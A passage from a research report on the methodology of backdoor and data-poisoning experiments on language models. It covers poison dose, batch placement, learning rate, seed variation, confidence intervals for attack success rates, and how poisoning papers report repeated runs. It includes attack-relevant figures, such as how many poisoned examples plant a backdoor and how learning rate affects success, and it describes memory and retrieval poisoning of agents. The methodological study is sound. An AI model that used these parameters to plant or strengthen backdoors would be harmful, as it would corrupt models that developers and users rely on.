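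These findings are hard to combine into one curve because the studies used different measures. An early example can change the course of training without leaving its exact wording in the model. Memorising a passage also differs from learning a backdoor, which has to work on inputs the model has never seen. The memorisation studies make it plausible that early poison fades, but we can't use them to predict a particular attack's success rate.

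### How many poisoned examples share a batch

Placement also determines how many poisoned examples share a batch. The October 2025 team tested this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. It resumed the original pretraining from saved copies of the model and added a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Each batch held 1,024 text sequences. The team varied the poison's share of each poisoned batch (its density) and how often poisoned batches occurred.

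At a given density of poisoned examples within the poisoned batches, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples to reach a given ASR, however many clean batches came between the poisoned ones. At higher densities, it reached that ASR in slightly fewer training steps but needed more poisoned examples.

The team hypothesizes that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on the number of successive updates that include poison. For example, 1,024 poisoned examples can fill one batch, half of each of two batches, or a tenth of each of ten. The model then gets one, two or ten updates from the same amount of poison.

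More updates could help because, when the examples are in separate batches, each later one can correct whatever the model still gets wrong. Within a single batch, training software computes the effect of every example using the same weights and combines the results into one update. If the examples all teach the same thing, many of them change the weights in nearly the same direction, and AdamW limits how far one update can go. The team did not test this mechanism directly, and higher density also leaves less clean text in the poisoned batches.

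Crowding of poisoned examples into the same batches probably explains little of the difference between ordinary shuffles. In a very large training set, nearly all of 250 poisoned documents will land in different batches. Even in Lelle's much smaller training set, a random shuffle spreads 25 poisoned examples over about 18 of the 36 batches in each pass, give or take two. If the software reshuffles the data for every pass, as is common, much of this small variation averages out over five passes.

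The Pythia experiments also tested whether a backdoor is harder to plant late in pretraining. The team took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each on up to ten fully poisoned batches, using the same low learning rate. Every copy reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches, with 95% confidence intervals computed from three seeds. The amount of earlier clean training therefore made little difference to how fast the model learned the backdoor.

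This result may not conflict with the Llama experiments, in which earlier harmless training seemed to block an attack with 20 examples. Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, and a dose that large could hide a modest change in how easily the model learns. The earlier training also differed, since Pythia had been trained on general text and Llama on a narrow set of harmless tasks. Because the team compared the three copies straight after poisoning, the test measures how quickly they learned the backdoor but not how long each would have kept it.

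When the team restored the original learning rates, which were higher earlier in pretraining, the copies still needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but the results for the earliest copy varied more across the three seeds. A higher learning rate can therefore make runs vary more even when it barely changes the typical result.

### The learning rate compared with the seed

The learning rate had a much larger effect when the same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid service, which lets customers multiply the default learning rate by a chosen number. With 1,000 training examples and the same English-to-German backdoor, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the multiplier fell from 16 to 1. This 4.5-fold increase over four halvings works out to about 46% more poisoned examples per halving, if each halving had the same proportional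 effect. These figures are approximate because the team tested counts in steps of ten.

In Lelle's main experiment, by comparison, changing the seed shifted the curve by about two poisoned examples out of roughly 20. The models and backdoors differ, so the figures can't give an exact ratio, but they suggest that a change in learning rate that many developers would consider routine can matter more than an unlucky seed. A claim that "50 examples are enough" is therefore incomplete without the learning rate.

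Chance still affected the GPT-3.5-turbo results. In the main experiment on this backdoor, the team trained most configurations twice. For the smaller training sets, they added a third run at 30 to 60 poisoned examples, the range in which the backdoor was taking hold, because results varied more there. Training used one example per batch and a single pass through the data, so crowding within batches cannot have caused the variation. The choice of poisoned examples, their order and randomness inside OpenAI's system could each have caused it.

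In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues varied the learning rate, poison count and seed in a single experiment. They updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of training an adapter, and planted a name in the model's answers to a particular task. Three tasks and three forms of planted content gave nine versions of the attack. They trained each version with every combination of two learning rates, two poison counts and two seeds, for a total of 72 models. They called an attack successful if its ASR was at least 60%.

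| Learning rate | Poison count | Successes, one seed | Successes, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 50 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Doubling the learning rate clearly had a larger effect than doubling the poison count or changing the seed. All 16 successes occurred at the higher learning rate. At that rate, doubling the poison count raised the number of successes from 7 to 9 out of 18, and each seed produced 8 out of 18.

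Sun and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison. They trained 18 of the low-rate models earlier without setting a seed, so the software used its default. The seeds may therefore not match in half of the 36 pairs that compare the two learning rates. This barely weakens the main result, because the other low-rate models also failed and the two seeds gave equal totals at the higher rate.

Equal totals can hide an effect of the seed, because one attack may have succeeded only with one seed and another only with the other. A 60% cut-off also hides changes that do not cross it. A further 54 models had other kinds of planted content, all at the higher learning rate and with 100 poisoned examples. One seed gave 10 successes out of 27 and the other gave 12. For place names, the counts were 2 and 4 out of 9.

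The low-rate failures don't show that the attack is impossible at that rate either. With the default seed, the highest ASR at the lower rate was 27.8%, and doubling the poison raised ASR in five of nine versions. More poison or longer training might have pushed some versions past 60%, as the GPT-3.5-turbo results suggest.

### Separating placement from other sources of chance

The 72-model experiment has a factorial design, so it includes every combination of the chosen settings. Changing one setting at a time from a single starting point would have needed fewer models but could have been misleading. Anyone who started from the lower learning rate would have seen no successes with either poison count and might have concluded that the count did not matter.

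An interaction occurs when the effect of one setting depends on another. For two factors, such as placement and initialisation, the result of run *r* with placement *i* and initialisation *j* is

ASRᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ.

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the average effect of the placement, bⱼ is the average effect of the initialisation, (ab)ᵢⱼ is the extra effect of combining the two, and eᵢⱼᵣ is whatever remains. Training models with every combination of placement and initialisation separates aᵢ from bⱼ. Separating (ab)ᵢⱼ from eᵢⱼᵣ also requires at least two runs of each combination that differ in something else, such as the order of the clean examples.

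*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) studied ordinary fine-tuning, using separate seeds for the data order and the initial weights of the final layer. It trained a model with every combination of these seeds on four language tasks. Fixing either the data order or the initial weights left about the same spread in results, with a standard deviation only slightly below that of all the runs together.

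Order and initialisation matter equally, but their effects do not seem to be independent. If they were, and nothing else mattered, holding one fixed would halve the variance and cut the standard deviation by 29%. The actual reduction was small, which suggests that much of the spread came from particular combinations of order and initial weights. An order that works badly with one set of initial weights may work well with another. On three of the four tasks, some runs also failed almost completely, which widened the spread.

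Similar evidence exists for pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage, using small Pythia models that differ only in data order or only in initial weights. The broad pattern was the same under both changes. Data order seemed to matter slightly more, but that is based largely on one seed. Neither of these studies involved poison, so they don't show how much of the variation in a backdoor's ASR comes from placement.

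Placement can also mean the position of the planted content within each poisoned answer. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Localize-and-Detect* but could not replicate the apparent effect. Shortening the answers while keeping every mention of the planted content gave a stronger result. ASR rose by a median of 25.6 percentage points across eight versions of the attack and three training seeds. With one seed, however, ASR rose in four versions and fell in the other four, while with the other two seeds it rose in seven and in all eight. A team that had used only one seed could therefore have reported either a nearly universal increase or a mixed result.

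## How much can one run and a small test set tell us?

A test on 100 prompts can show fairly well how often a backdoor works in one trained model, but not how well the same attack would work on another model trained under the same configuration. Adding more prompts barely helps with the second question.

Researchers usually express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. For one trained model, the true value is its ASR over all prompts of the kind tested, and repeating the study means testing the same model on a new sample of those prompts.

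### Intervals for one trained model

Suppose a model gives one answer to each of *n* independently chosen prompts. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the ASR is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the observed ASR as a fraction. The usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. At an ASR of 50%, that is about ±10 percentage points with 100 prompts and ±6 with 300.

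The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The average of many independent results approximately follows this curve, by the central limit theorem. The approximation is poor near 0% and 100%, where many poisoning results lie. If a backdoor fails on all 50 test prompts, *p* is 0 and so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 failures can't prove that the attack never works.

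The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed ASR. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or below the observed one, and its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or above it. With no successes in 50 prompts, the upper limit *U* satisfies (1 − *U*)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *U* is 7.1%. With 60 successes in 60 prompts, the lower limit *L* satisfies *L*⁶⁰ = 0.025, so *L* is 94.0%.

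| Successes | Normal interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) | Clopper-Pearson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40.2 to 59.8 | 40.4 to 59.6 | 39.8 to 60.2 |
| 150 of 300 | 44.3 to 55.7 | 44.4 to 55.6 | 44.2 to 55.8 |
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 7.1 |
| 1 of 60 | −1.6 to 4.9 | 0.3 to 8.9 | 0.0 to 8.9 |
| 60 of 60 | 100 to 100 | 94.0 to 100 | 94.0 to 100 |

Lelle's unpoisoned adapter and the adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples each let through 1 of 60 injections. Either could have had a true rate of almost 9%, so the test could easily have missed a backdoor that worked on one prompt in twenty.

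### When is the normal interval good enough?

Two papers on language-model testing give different advice about normal intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them by default. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and considers bootstrapping, which resamples the data, unnecessary in ordinary cases. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against normal intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

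Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four test sizes, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that initially treated every success rate as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two methods to Clopper-Pearson, which usually gives wider intervals than necessary.

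The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all the simulated rates, and coverage can be much worse at low rates. If the true ASR is 2%, 36% of 50-prompt tests will have no successes, because 0.98⁵⁰ is 0.36. The normal interval misses the true rate in all of those tests, so it contains the true rate at most 64% of the time. A Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal one for a small test of a backdoor.

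The two papers agree about large tests. Bowyer and colleagues accept confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when a benchmark has thousands of independent questions, and most of Miller's examples are that large. Both papers also recommend accounting for related questions, but they disagree about how to do so in a small test.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

A binomial interval is too narrow if researchers count several answers to the same prompt as independent results. Miller divides the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

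Var(average score) = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / *n*.

The variance of a measured success rate has two parts, one because some prompts are easier than others and one because sampled answers to the same prompt can differ. Collecting *K* answers per prompt divides only the second part by *K*. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two parts for a single answer are 1/12 and 1/6, so repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Under the same assumption, the 90 responses behind each ASR in *Localize-and-Detect*, three for each of 30 prompts, give about the same precision as single answers to 54 prompts.

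Greedy decoding removes the randomness in the answers, but Miller advises against using it only to reduce noise, because it can change what is being measured. Suppose a model gives one-word answers and its success rates on individual prompts are spread evenly between one third and 100%. Its average ASR is 67% under ordinary sampling but 75% under greedy decoding, which always succeeds on prompts with a rate above 50% and always fails on the rest.

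Different prompts can also be related, for example when researchers write them from a few templates. If each template is used for *c* prompts and results for two prompts from the same template have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, called the design effect.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates and a ρ of 0.74, the design effect is 7.7. The 100 problems therefore gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

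Bootstrapping can account for related prompts. A researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing whole templates instead of single problems keeps related results together. In Qiu's test, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to 85%, still below the intended 95%, because 10 templates are a small sample of all possible templates. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software repository, intervals made by resampling repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other problems worked better. On the mathematics tests, 93% to 98% of those intervals contained the true score when the score was the average success of single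 attempts.

Miller instead recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results from the same source. On one reading benchmark, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were still unreliable in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters performed well at every test size. They had generated the data from that model, which gave it an advantage, but Qiu's results also show that a handful of sources is too few to estimate how much sources vary.

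### Two examples from poisoned memory and retrieval

Two 2026 poisoning studies report intervals for small or related sets of test cases. In both, the attackers corrupted information that an already trained model reads when it answers. Neither study trained a model on the poison, so the intervals don't include variation from retraining.

In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that turn past experiences into long-term memory. They created 1,016 cases, some with several test queries, and computed intervals by resampling whole cases 10,000 times. One attack used genuine experiences to make an agent apply a rule too widely. It had an ASR of 46.9% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with an interval of 40.4% to 53.4%. The published counts imply that this ASR came from about 340 queries, most of them in pairs from the same case. Treating the queries as independent would have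 given a narrower interval of 41.6% to 52.2%.

Different cases may also be related, because Pan and colleagues built all 1,016 cases from 235 families of scenarios. One family could supply a case for each of the five attacks in the benchmark. Resampling whole families would be safer for averages over the five attacks.

The choice of denominator affected the attack success rate more than sampling error did. Pan and colleagues counted only queries that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory. On free-form questions, the average rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 65.0%, with an interval of 61.0% to 68.9%. When they divided the same successes by all the relevant queries, the rate fell to 37.2%.

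*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for systems that retrieve documents before answering, where an attacker has planted documents containing false claims. On a set of 50 scientific queries, the defended system endorsed the false claim once, an ASR of 2.0%. The paper labels its 95% interval of 0.1% to 10.7% a Wilson interval, but the numbers match Clopper-Pearson. The Wilson interval would be 0.4% to 10.5%, so the mislabelling makes little practical difference.

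In a second test, with 98 newly drawn queries, the ASR against the same defence was 46.9%, far above the interval from the first test. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the change to the random choice of queries. But if the true ASR were 46.9% and the queries were independent, the chance of at most one success in 50 would be less than one in a trillion.

Something else probably differed between the tests. The paper's limitations section attributes the 46.9% to an attack using several planted documents that support one another, whereas elsewhere the paper describes the first test as using a single planted document per query. The ASR without any defence rose only from 62.0% to 65.3%, so the new queries do not seem to have been much easier to attack. A binomial interval covers only the chance variation from drawing similar queries under the same conditions, not a change in the attack.

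### One model or the whole configuration?

A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs an interval for that model. A claim that a given number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor applies to any model trained with the same configuration, so its interval must also include run-to-run variation.

If a team tests each of *R* runs on the same *m* prompts, the result of run *r* on prompt *j* is

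*y*ᵣⱼ = μ + *u*ᵣ + *v*ⱼ + *e*ᵣⱼ.

As before, μ is the configuration's average ASR and *u*ᵣ is the run's departure from it. The new term *v*ⱼ is how much easier or harder than average the prompt is for the attacker across all runs. The residual *e*ᵣⱼ is everything else, including randomness in the answer and any quirk of that run on that prompt. The variance of the mean over all runs and prompts is

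Var(mean ASR) = σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(prompt)/*m* + σ²(residual)/(*Rm*),

where σ²(run), σ²(prompt) and σ²(residual) are the variances of *u*, *v* and *e*. Adding prompts shrinks only the second and third terms.

Suppose the average ASR is 50% and the standard deviation between runs is 15 percentage points, similar to the values Lelle measured where the backdoor was taking hold. The variance of one success-or-failure result is 0.25. Differences between runs account for 0.15², or 0.0225, which leaves 0.2275 for prompts and residuals. With one run and 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.0225 + 0.2275/100), or 15.7 points. With 1,000 prompts, it is 15.1 points.

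The table also shows what happens if the team spreads 1,000 answers over several runs, assuming that prompts and residuals each account for half of the remaining variance.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Standard error of mean ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.9 |

For the single run with 1,000 prompts, the binomial interval is about ±3 points. That is fair for the one trained model, but the uncertainty about the configuration is about ±30 points. The team could not calculate the ±30 figure from its own data, because one run provides no estimate of the variation between runs.

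Pooling answers from several runs causes a similar error. For Lelle's three adapters with 20 poisoned examples, treating all 180 answers as independent would give an interval of about ±6 points around the mean of 72.8%, even though the standard deviation between the adapters was 17.1 points.

When two models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences, so that the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels out. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives one half.) This still compares only two particular models, so if each comes from a single run under a different configuration, luck in training could explain even a very clear difference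 between them.

An error bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which variation it covers. A conference checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tells authors to state this and to say whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Intervals from a few runs

With several runs, researchers can calculate an interval for the configuration's mean from the ASR of each run:

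mean ± *t* × *s*/√*R*,

where *s* is the sample standard deviation of the runs' ASRs. The multiplier *t* replaces 1.96 and is larger because *s* is itself uncertain. If *s* is 15 points, the intervals are as follows:

| Runs | Multiplier *t* | 95% interval around the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±135 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±37 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±19 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±11 |

The interval for three runs is so wide because three results give a very poor estimate of the spread. Under the bell-curve assumption behind the *t* interval, a measured standard deviation of 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 8 to 94 points. The upper part of that range is impossible here, because results between 0% and 100% can't have a true standard deviation above 50 points.

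When all the runs share the same test prompts, the *t* interval also doesn't account for random variation in the choice of prompts, which shifts the mean without increasing *s*. The interval therefore applies only to the configuration's average ASR on those prompts.

For Lelle's adapters with 20 poisoned examples, the *t* interval runs from 30% to 115%. The upper limit is impossible because the method does not restrict the interval to values between 0% and 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values, but would not correct the assumption that results across runs follow a bell curve.

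That assumption fails badly when runs cluster near 0% and 100%. Suppose 80% of runs learn the backdoor completely and the rest do not learn it at all, so the true mean is 80%. A team that trains three models has a 51% chance of seeing three successes. The standard deviation is then zero, and the *t* interval runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true mean. If one of the three runs fails, the interval becomes 67% ± 143 points.

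In this situation, researchers should publish the ASR of every run and count how many exceed a threshold chosen before the experiment. The count has a binomial distribution, so a Clopper-Pearson interval can show the uncertainty in the share of runs that succeed. If three runs out of three succeed, the lower limit of the 95% interval is only 29%. It is 48% for five out of five and 69% for ten out of ten.

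The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval is useful with so few runs. The Wilson lower limit for successes in three out of three runs is 44%, but a configuration with a 43% success rate would produce that result 8% of the time.

If the results are spread across the scale, the range from the lowest to the highest run gives a simple interval for the configuration's median ASR. The interval misses the median only if every run falls on the same side of it, so its chance of containing the median is at least 1 − 2 × (1/2)ᴿ for R runs. That is 75% for three runs, 94% for five and 97% for six. Bootstrapping three runs does not improve on this, because the middle 95% of the resampled means also extends from the lowest result to the highest.

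## How often do papers report repeated runs and uncertainty?

Nobody appears to have published an audit of language-model poisoning papers that counts training runs, test prompts and confidence intervals, so the share of papers that rely on one run per configuration is unknown. Audits of related research found that many papers give no measure of uncertainty. Several well-documented poisoning studies repeat a small side experiment but take their main results from single runs.

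### What the nearest audits counted

The systematic review by Fendley and colleagues is the closest match by subject. The reviewers recorded details of 65 papers, such as the models attacked, the datasets, the number and type of GPUs, the poison rate and the ASR. Their published list of fields has no entry for runs, seeds, test-set size or intervals. An ASR of 90% would therefore look the same in the review whether it came from one model tested on 50 prompts or from ten models tested on 1,000.

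Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. About 80% of the papers provided code, 58% tested an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Their list of recorded fields also leaves out runs and seeds, although they recommend repeated runs after finding large variation in their own tests. Most of the papers concern image classifiers, and over 73% of the defences were tested on one of two collections of very small images, so even a count of repeated runs in this sample would reveal little about language models.

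For *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), fifteen researchers checked 72 language-model papers from security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. The nine include test data that leaks into training, results that depend on the wording of a prompt, and model names that do not identify an exact version, but they do not include failure to repeat runs. Evertz and colleagues chose problems that language models create or make worse, and unrepeated training is a much older problem, so its absence from the list is not evidence that the 72 papers repeated their runs.

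*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) counted how researchers use seeds. In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The site showed at most 100 results, of which 85 were suitable. Bethard classified the use of seeds in 48 of these as risky. Of those 48 articles, 24 used a single fixed seed, and the other 24 compared methods by changing only the seed, which Bethard considers too narrow a test.

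Only the 24 fixed-seed articles, or 28% of the sample, clearly relied on one run. The 48 articles make up 56%, but they include the 24 comparisons, which trained several models each. The remaining articles also trained several models, 12 to measure sensitivity to the seed, 12 to keep the best model, and 13 to combine the models into one. The true single-run share is probably higher than 28%, because the search could not find articles that never mention a seed, and Bethard expects that many of those used one fixed seed. The sample also depends on how the site ranked its results, and one person classified all the articles.

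Two other audits looked for any statement of uncertainty. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 29 reviewers did not always classify papers the same way. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement across all the review questions was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Benchmark papers also mostly test existing models, so the 16.0% concerns uncertainty from testing more than variation between training runs.

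The problem is older than chat models. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, reviewed 121 papers on prediction methods from a leading machine-learning conference in 2017. They found confidence intervals in 32% of the papers and a formal statistical comparison of methods in 3%. None of the papers with intervals explained the calculation or cited a source for it. The two audits covered different kinds of research and counted different things, so the later audit's lower figure does not show that reporting has got worse.

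### Reporting in ten poisoning studies

Individual studies give more detail than the audits, but they don't show how common repeated runs and uncertainty reporting are. The table below covers ten studies in which researchers trained language models on poisoned data, in instruction tuning, preference learning or pretraining. Most date from 2025 or 2026. Several are included because they report something about variation between runs, so the table probably makes repeated runs look more common than they are.

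Four of the ten papers are new to this report. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor whose trigger is a word the model wrote earlier in the conversation. *Winter Soldier* (2025) is about planting secret responses during pretraining. *TARE* (2026) measures how much general ability a model loses when a developer applies a backdoor defence.

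| Study | Training stage | Runs per configuration | What changes between runs | Published spread or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Instruction tuning | 3 for one model in the classification attack; not stated for the other attack | Poisoned examples and seed in the classification attack; not stated for the other | Mean for the classification attack; range for the other |
| Shu and colleagues | Instruction tuning | 1 in the main results; 3 in a side experiment | Which examples carry the poison | Standard deviation in the side experiment |
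| October 2025 team | Fine-tuning and resumed pretraining | 5 for Llama; 3 for Pythia; usually 2 for GPT-3.5-turbo | Seed, for Pythia | Median for Llama; 95% interval for Pythia |
| *PoisonForge* | Instruction tuning | 1 in the main benchmark; 3 in a check of 48 configurations | Poisoned examples | Standard error over repeated answers; spread across seeds in the check |
| Lelle | Fine-tuning | 1 in the first sweep; 3 in the second | Poisoned examples, initialisation and data order | Standard deviation in the second sweep |
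| *Localize-and-Detect* | Instruction tuning | 1 in the main set; 2 or 3 in follow-up experiments | Initialisation and trainer seed | Results for each seed |
| Fu and colleagues | Preference learning | One result each; no repeats reported | Not applicable | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | One result each in the main table | Not applicable | None in the main table |
| *Winter Soldier* | Pretraining | A new model trained on the finished poison | Initialisation | p-value |
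| *TARE* | Fine-tuning, then defence | 8 in the language-model experiment | Poisoning, training and both defences | 95% interval over the 8 runs |

Four of these studies (Shu and colleagues, Lelle, *PoisonForge* and *Localize-and-Detect*) repeat only part of their work. An audit that checked only whether a paper contains repeated runs would count all four as "yes", so a useful audit would have to check whether the repeats cover the result in the abstract.

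The spreads also measure different things. *TARE* comes closest to a full repeat of an experiment. For each of eight seeds, the researchers started again from the original model, poisoned it, trained an unpoisoned twin for comparison and applied two defences. Each defence succeeded with seven of the eight seeds, and both succeeded with six. The researchers averaged the results of the successful defences within each seed, which left a single defence for two of the seeds, and then computed an overall figure and its interval from the eight seed-level values. The 14 successful results were not independent, because defences tested with the same seed started from the same poisoned model and shared its random variation.

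The p-value in *Winter Soldier* has a narrower meaning. It is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the model had never trained on the poison. The researchers drew the pieces of each secret response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 word pieces, then checked how often the right piece was among the model's top guesses. An unpoisoned model would have a given piece in its top 20 only 0.04% of the time. Two such hits in a ten-piece response would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

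Such a small p-value is very strong evidence that this particular model learned the secret. But it doesn't show how many other training runs would have learned it, because the calculation takes the trained model as given. As an important safeguard, the researchers optimised the poison using one model and tested it by training another from a different initialisation, so the attack had to work on a model it was not tailored to.

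Test sizes vary even more than the number of runs. The last column below uses the simple normal approximation to show how far a measured ASR of 50% could be from the model's true ASR because of the limited number of prompts.

| Study | Test behind one ASR | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, smallest case | 25 conversations | ±20 |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | 30 prompts, three answers each | ±10 to ±18 |
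| Lelle | 60 prompts | ±13 |
| *PoisonForge* | 500 prompts, three answers each | ±3 to ±4 |
| Fu and colleagues, planted content | 8,552 prompts | ±1 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) only from conversations in which the model had already written the trigger word. The number of these conversations is not obvious from the paper, but the published percentages fit a total of 100 harmful conversations per model, of which between 25 and 69 counted towards the ASR. For Google's Gemma model at a poison rate of 5%, the reported ASR of 100% appears to mean 25 successes out of 25, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 86% to 100%.

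Fu and colleagues used 8,552 test prompts, enough to measure each trained model to within about one percentage point, but their paper contains no information about how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

### Why researchers skip repeats

The most obvious reason not to repeat runs is the computing time. Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 experiments on image models, which took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half per experiment. Running every experiment ten times would have taken more than four and a half years. Instead, they repeated one combination of dataset, network, attack and poison rate ten times. Including preparation and failed runs, the project used up the yearly allocation of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

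Pretraining takes even more computing power. *Winter Soldier* trained each test model from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, and used only three small model sizes to save computing time. Fu and colleagues say they lacked the resources for extensive tests of models with 30 billion or more parameters. They do not list the lack of repeated runs among their limitations.

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between repeating a configuration and trying another one. Shu and colleagues would have needed 144 models to run each of their 48 main configurations three times. With the same number of models, they could instead test three times as many model sizes, attacks or poison rates, which may look like a larger contribution.

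But computing time can't explain every single-run result. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on small image classifiers, reports averages over 100 independent trials, with error bars of plus or minus one standard error. When an attack had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, the researchers calculated the error bar as if the success rate were 50%, which avoids a misleading error of zero. Some language-model experiments also take little computing time. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes about 1,094 runs, each including data generation, training and testing, with five training seeds per condition. The runs took about 518 hours in total on consumer graphics cards, or less than half an hour each.

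Habit probably plays a part too. Some of the articles in Bethard's sample present a fixed seed as ensuring consistency or reproducibility, which suggests the researchers saw it as good practice. Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly. Nobody seems to have surveyed poisoning researchers about their reasons, so this evidence is indirect.

Conference rules also allow single runs. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient testing of language models, reprints a conference checklist with a question about whether the authors report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors answer and write a justification, so a team that lacked the resources to repeat its runs can answer "no" and explain why. Reviewers then decide how much that matters.

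A "yes" does not guarantee repeated training either. Authors may answer "yes" if they provide error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. The error bars in the main *PoisonForge* chart seem to qualify, although they reflect only repeated answers from the same trained models.

The checklist also allows one-sigma error bars if they are labeled as such. If sigma means the standard error of the mean, a one-sigma bar contains the true mean about 68% of the time with many runs, and a two-sigma bar about 95% of the time. With three runs, those figures fall to 58% and 82%, even if the results follow a bell curve, so error bars that follow the checklist can still make results look more certain than they are.

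### Can many configurations replace repeats?

Researchers who train each configuration only once can still support claims about averages and trends if they test dozens of configurations, because luck in individual runs averages out. The result for any one configuration could still be due to luck.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from training text that another model wrote, although the text seems unrelated to that preference. The researchers who studied this tested many possible objects of preference and treated each as one replication of the broad claim that such transmission happens. They warn against treating a narrow confidence interval for a single object as a separate significance test for that object.

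In that study, the five seeds changed the initialisation and the data order, but all five runs for a given preference used the same generated dataset. The intervals therefore don't include variation from generating the data. Comparing many preferences also helps to capture some of this variation, because each preference has its own dataset.

For an average, breadth can even be better than repetition. Suppose a team tests *C* configurations, chosen at random from those it cares about, with *R* runs of each. Ignoring test error, the variance of the overall mean is

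Var(mean ASR) = σ²(configuration)/*C* + σ²(run)/(*CR*),

where σ²(configuration) is the variance of the true averages of different configurations. If the team can afford 48 runs, then *CR* is fixed at 48 and only the first term depends on how it divides them. Say that the standard deviation is 20 points between configurations and 15 points between runs. With 48 configurations and one run of each, the standard error of the mean is 3.6 points. With 16 configurations and three runs of each, it is 5.4 points.

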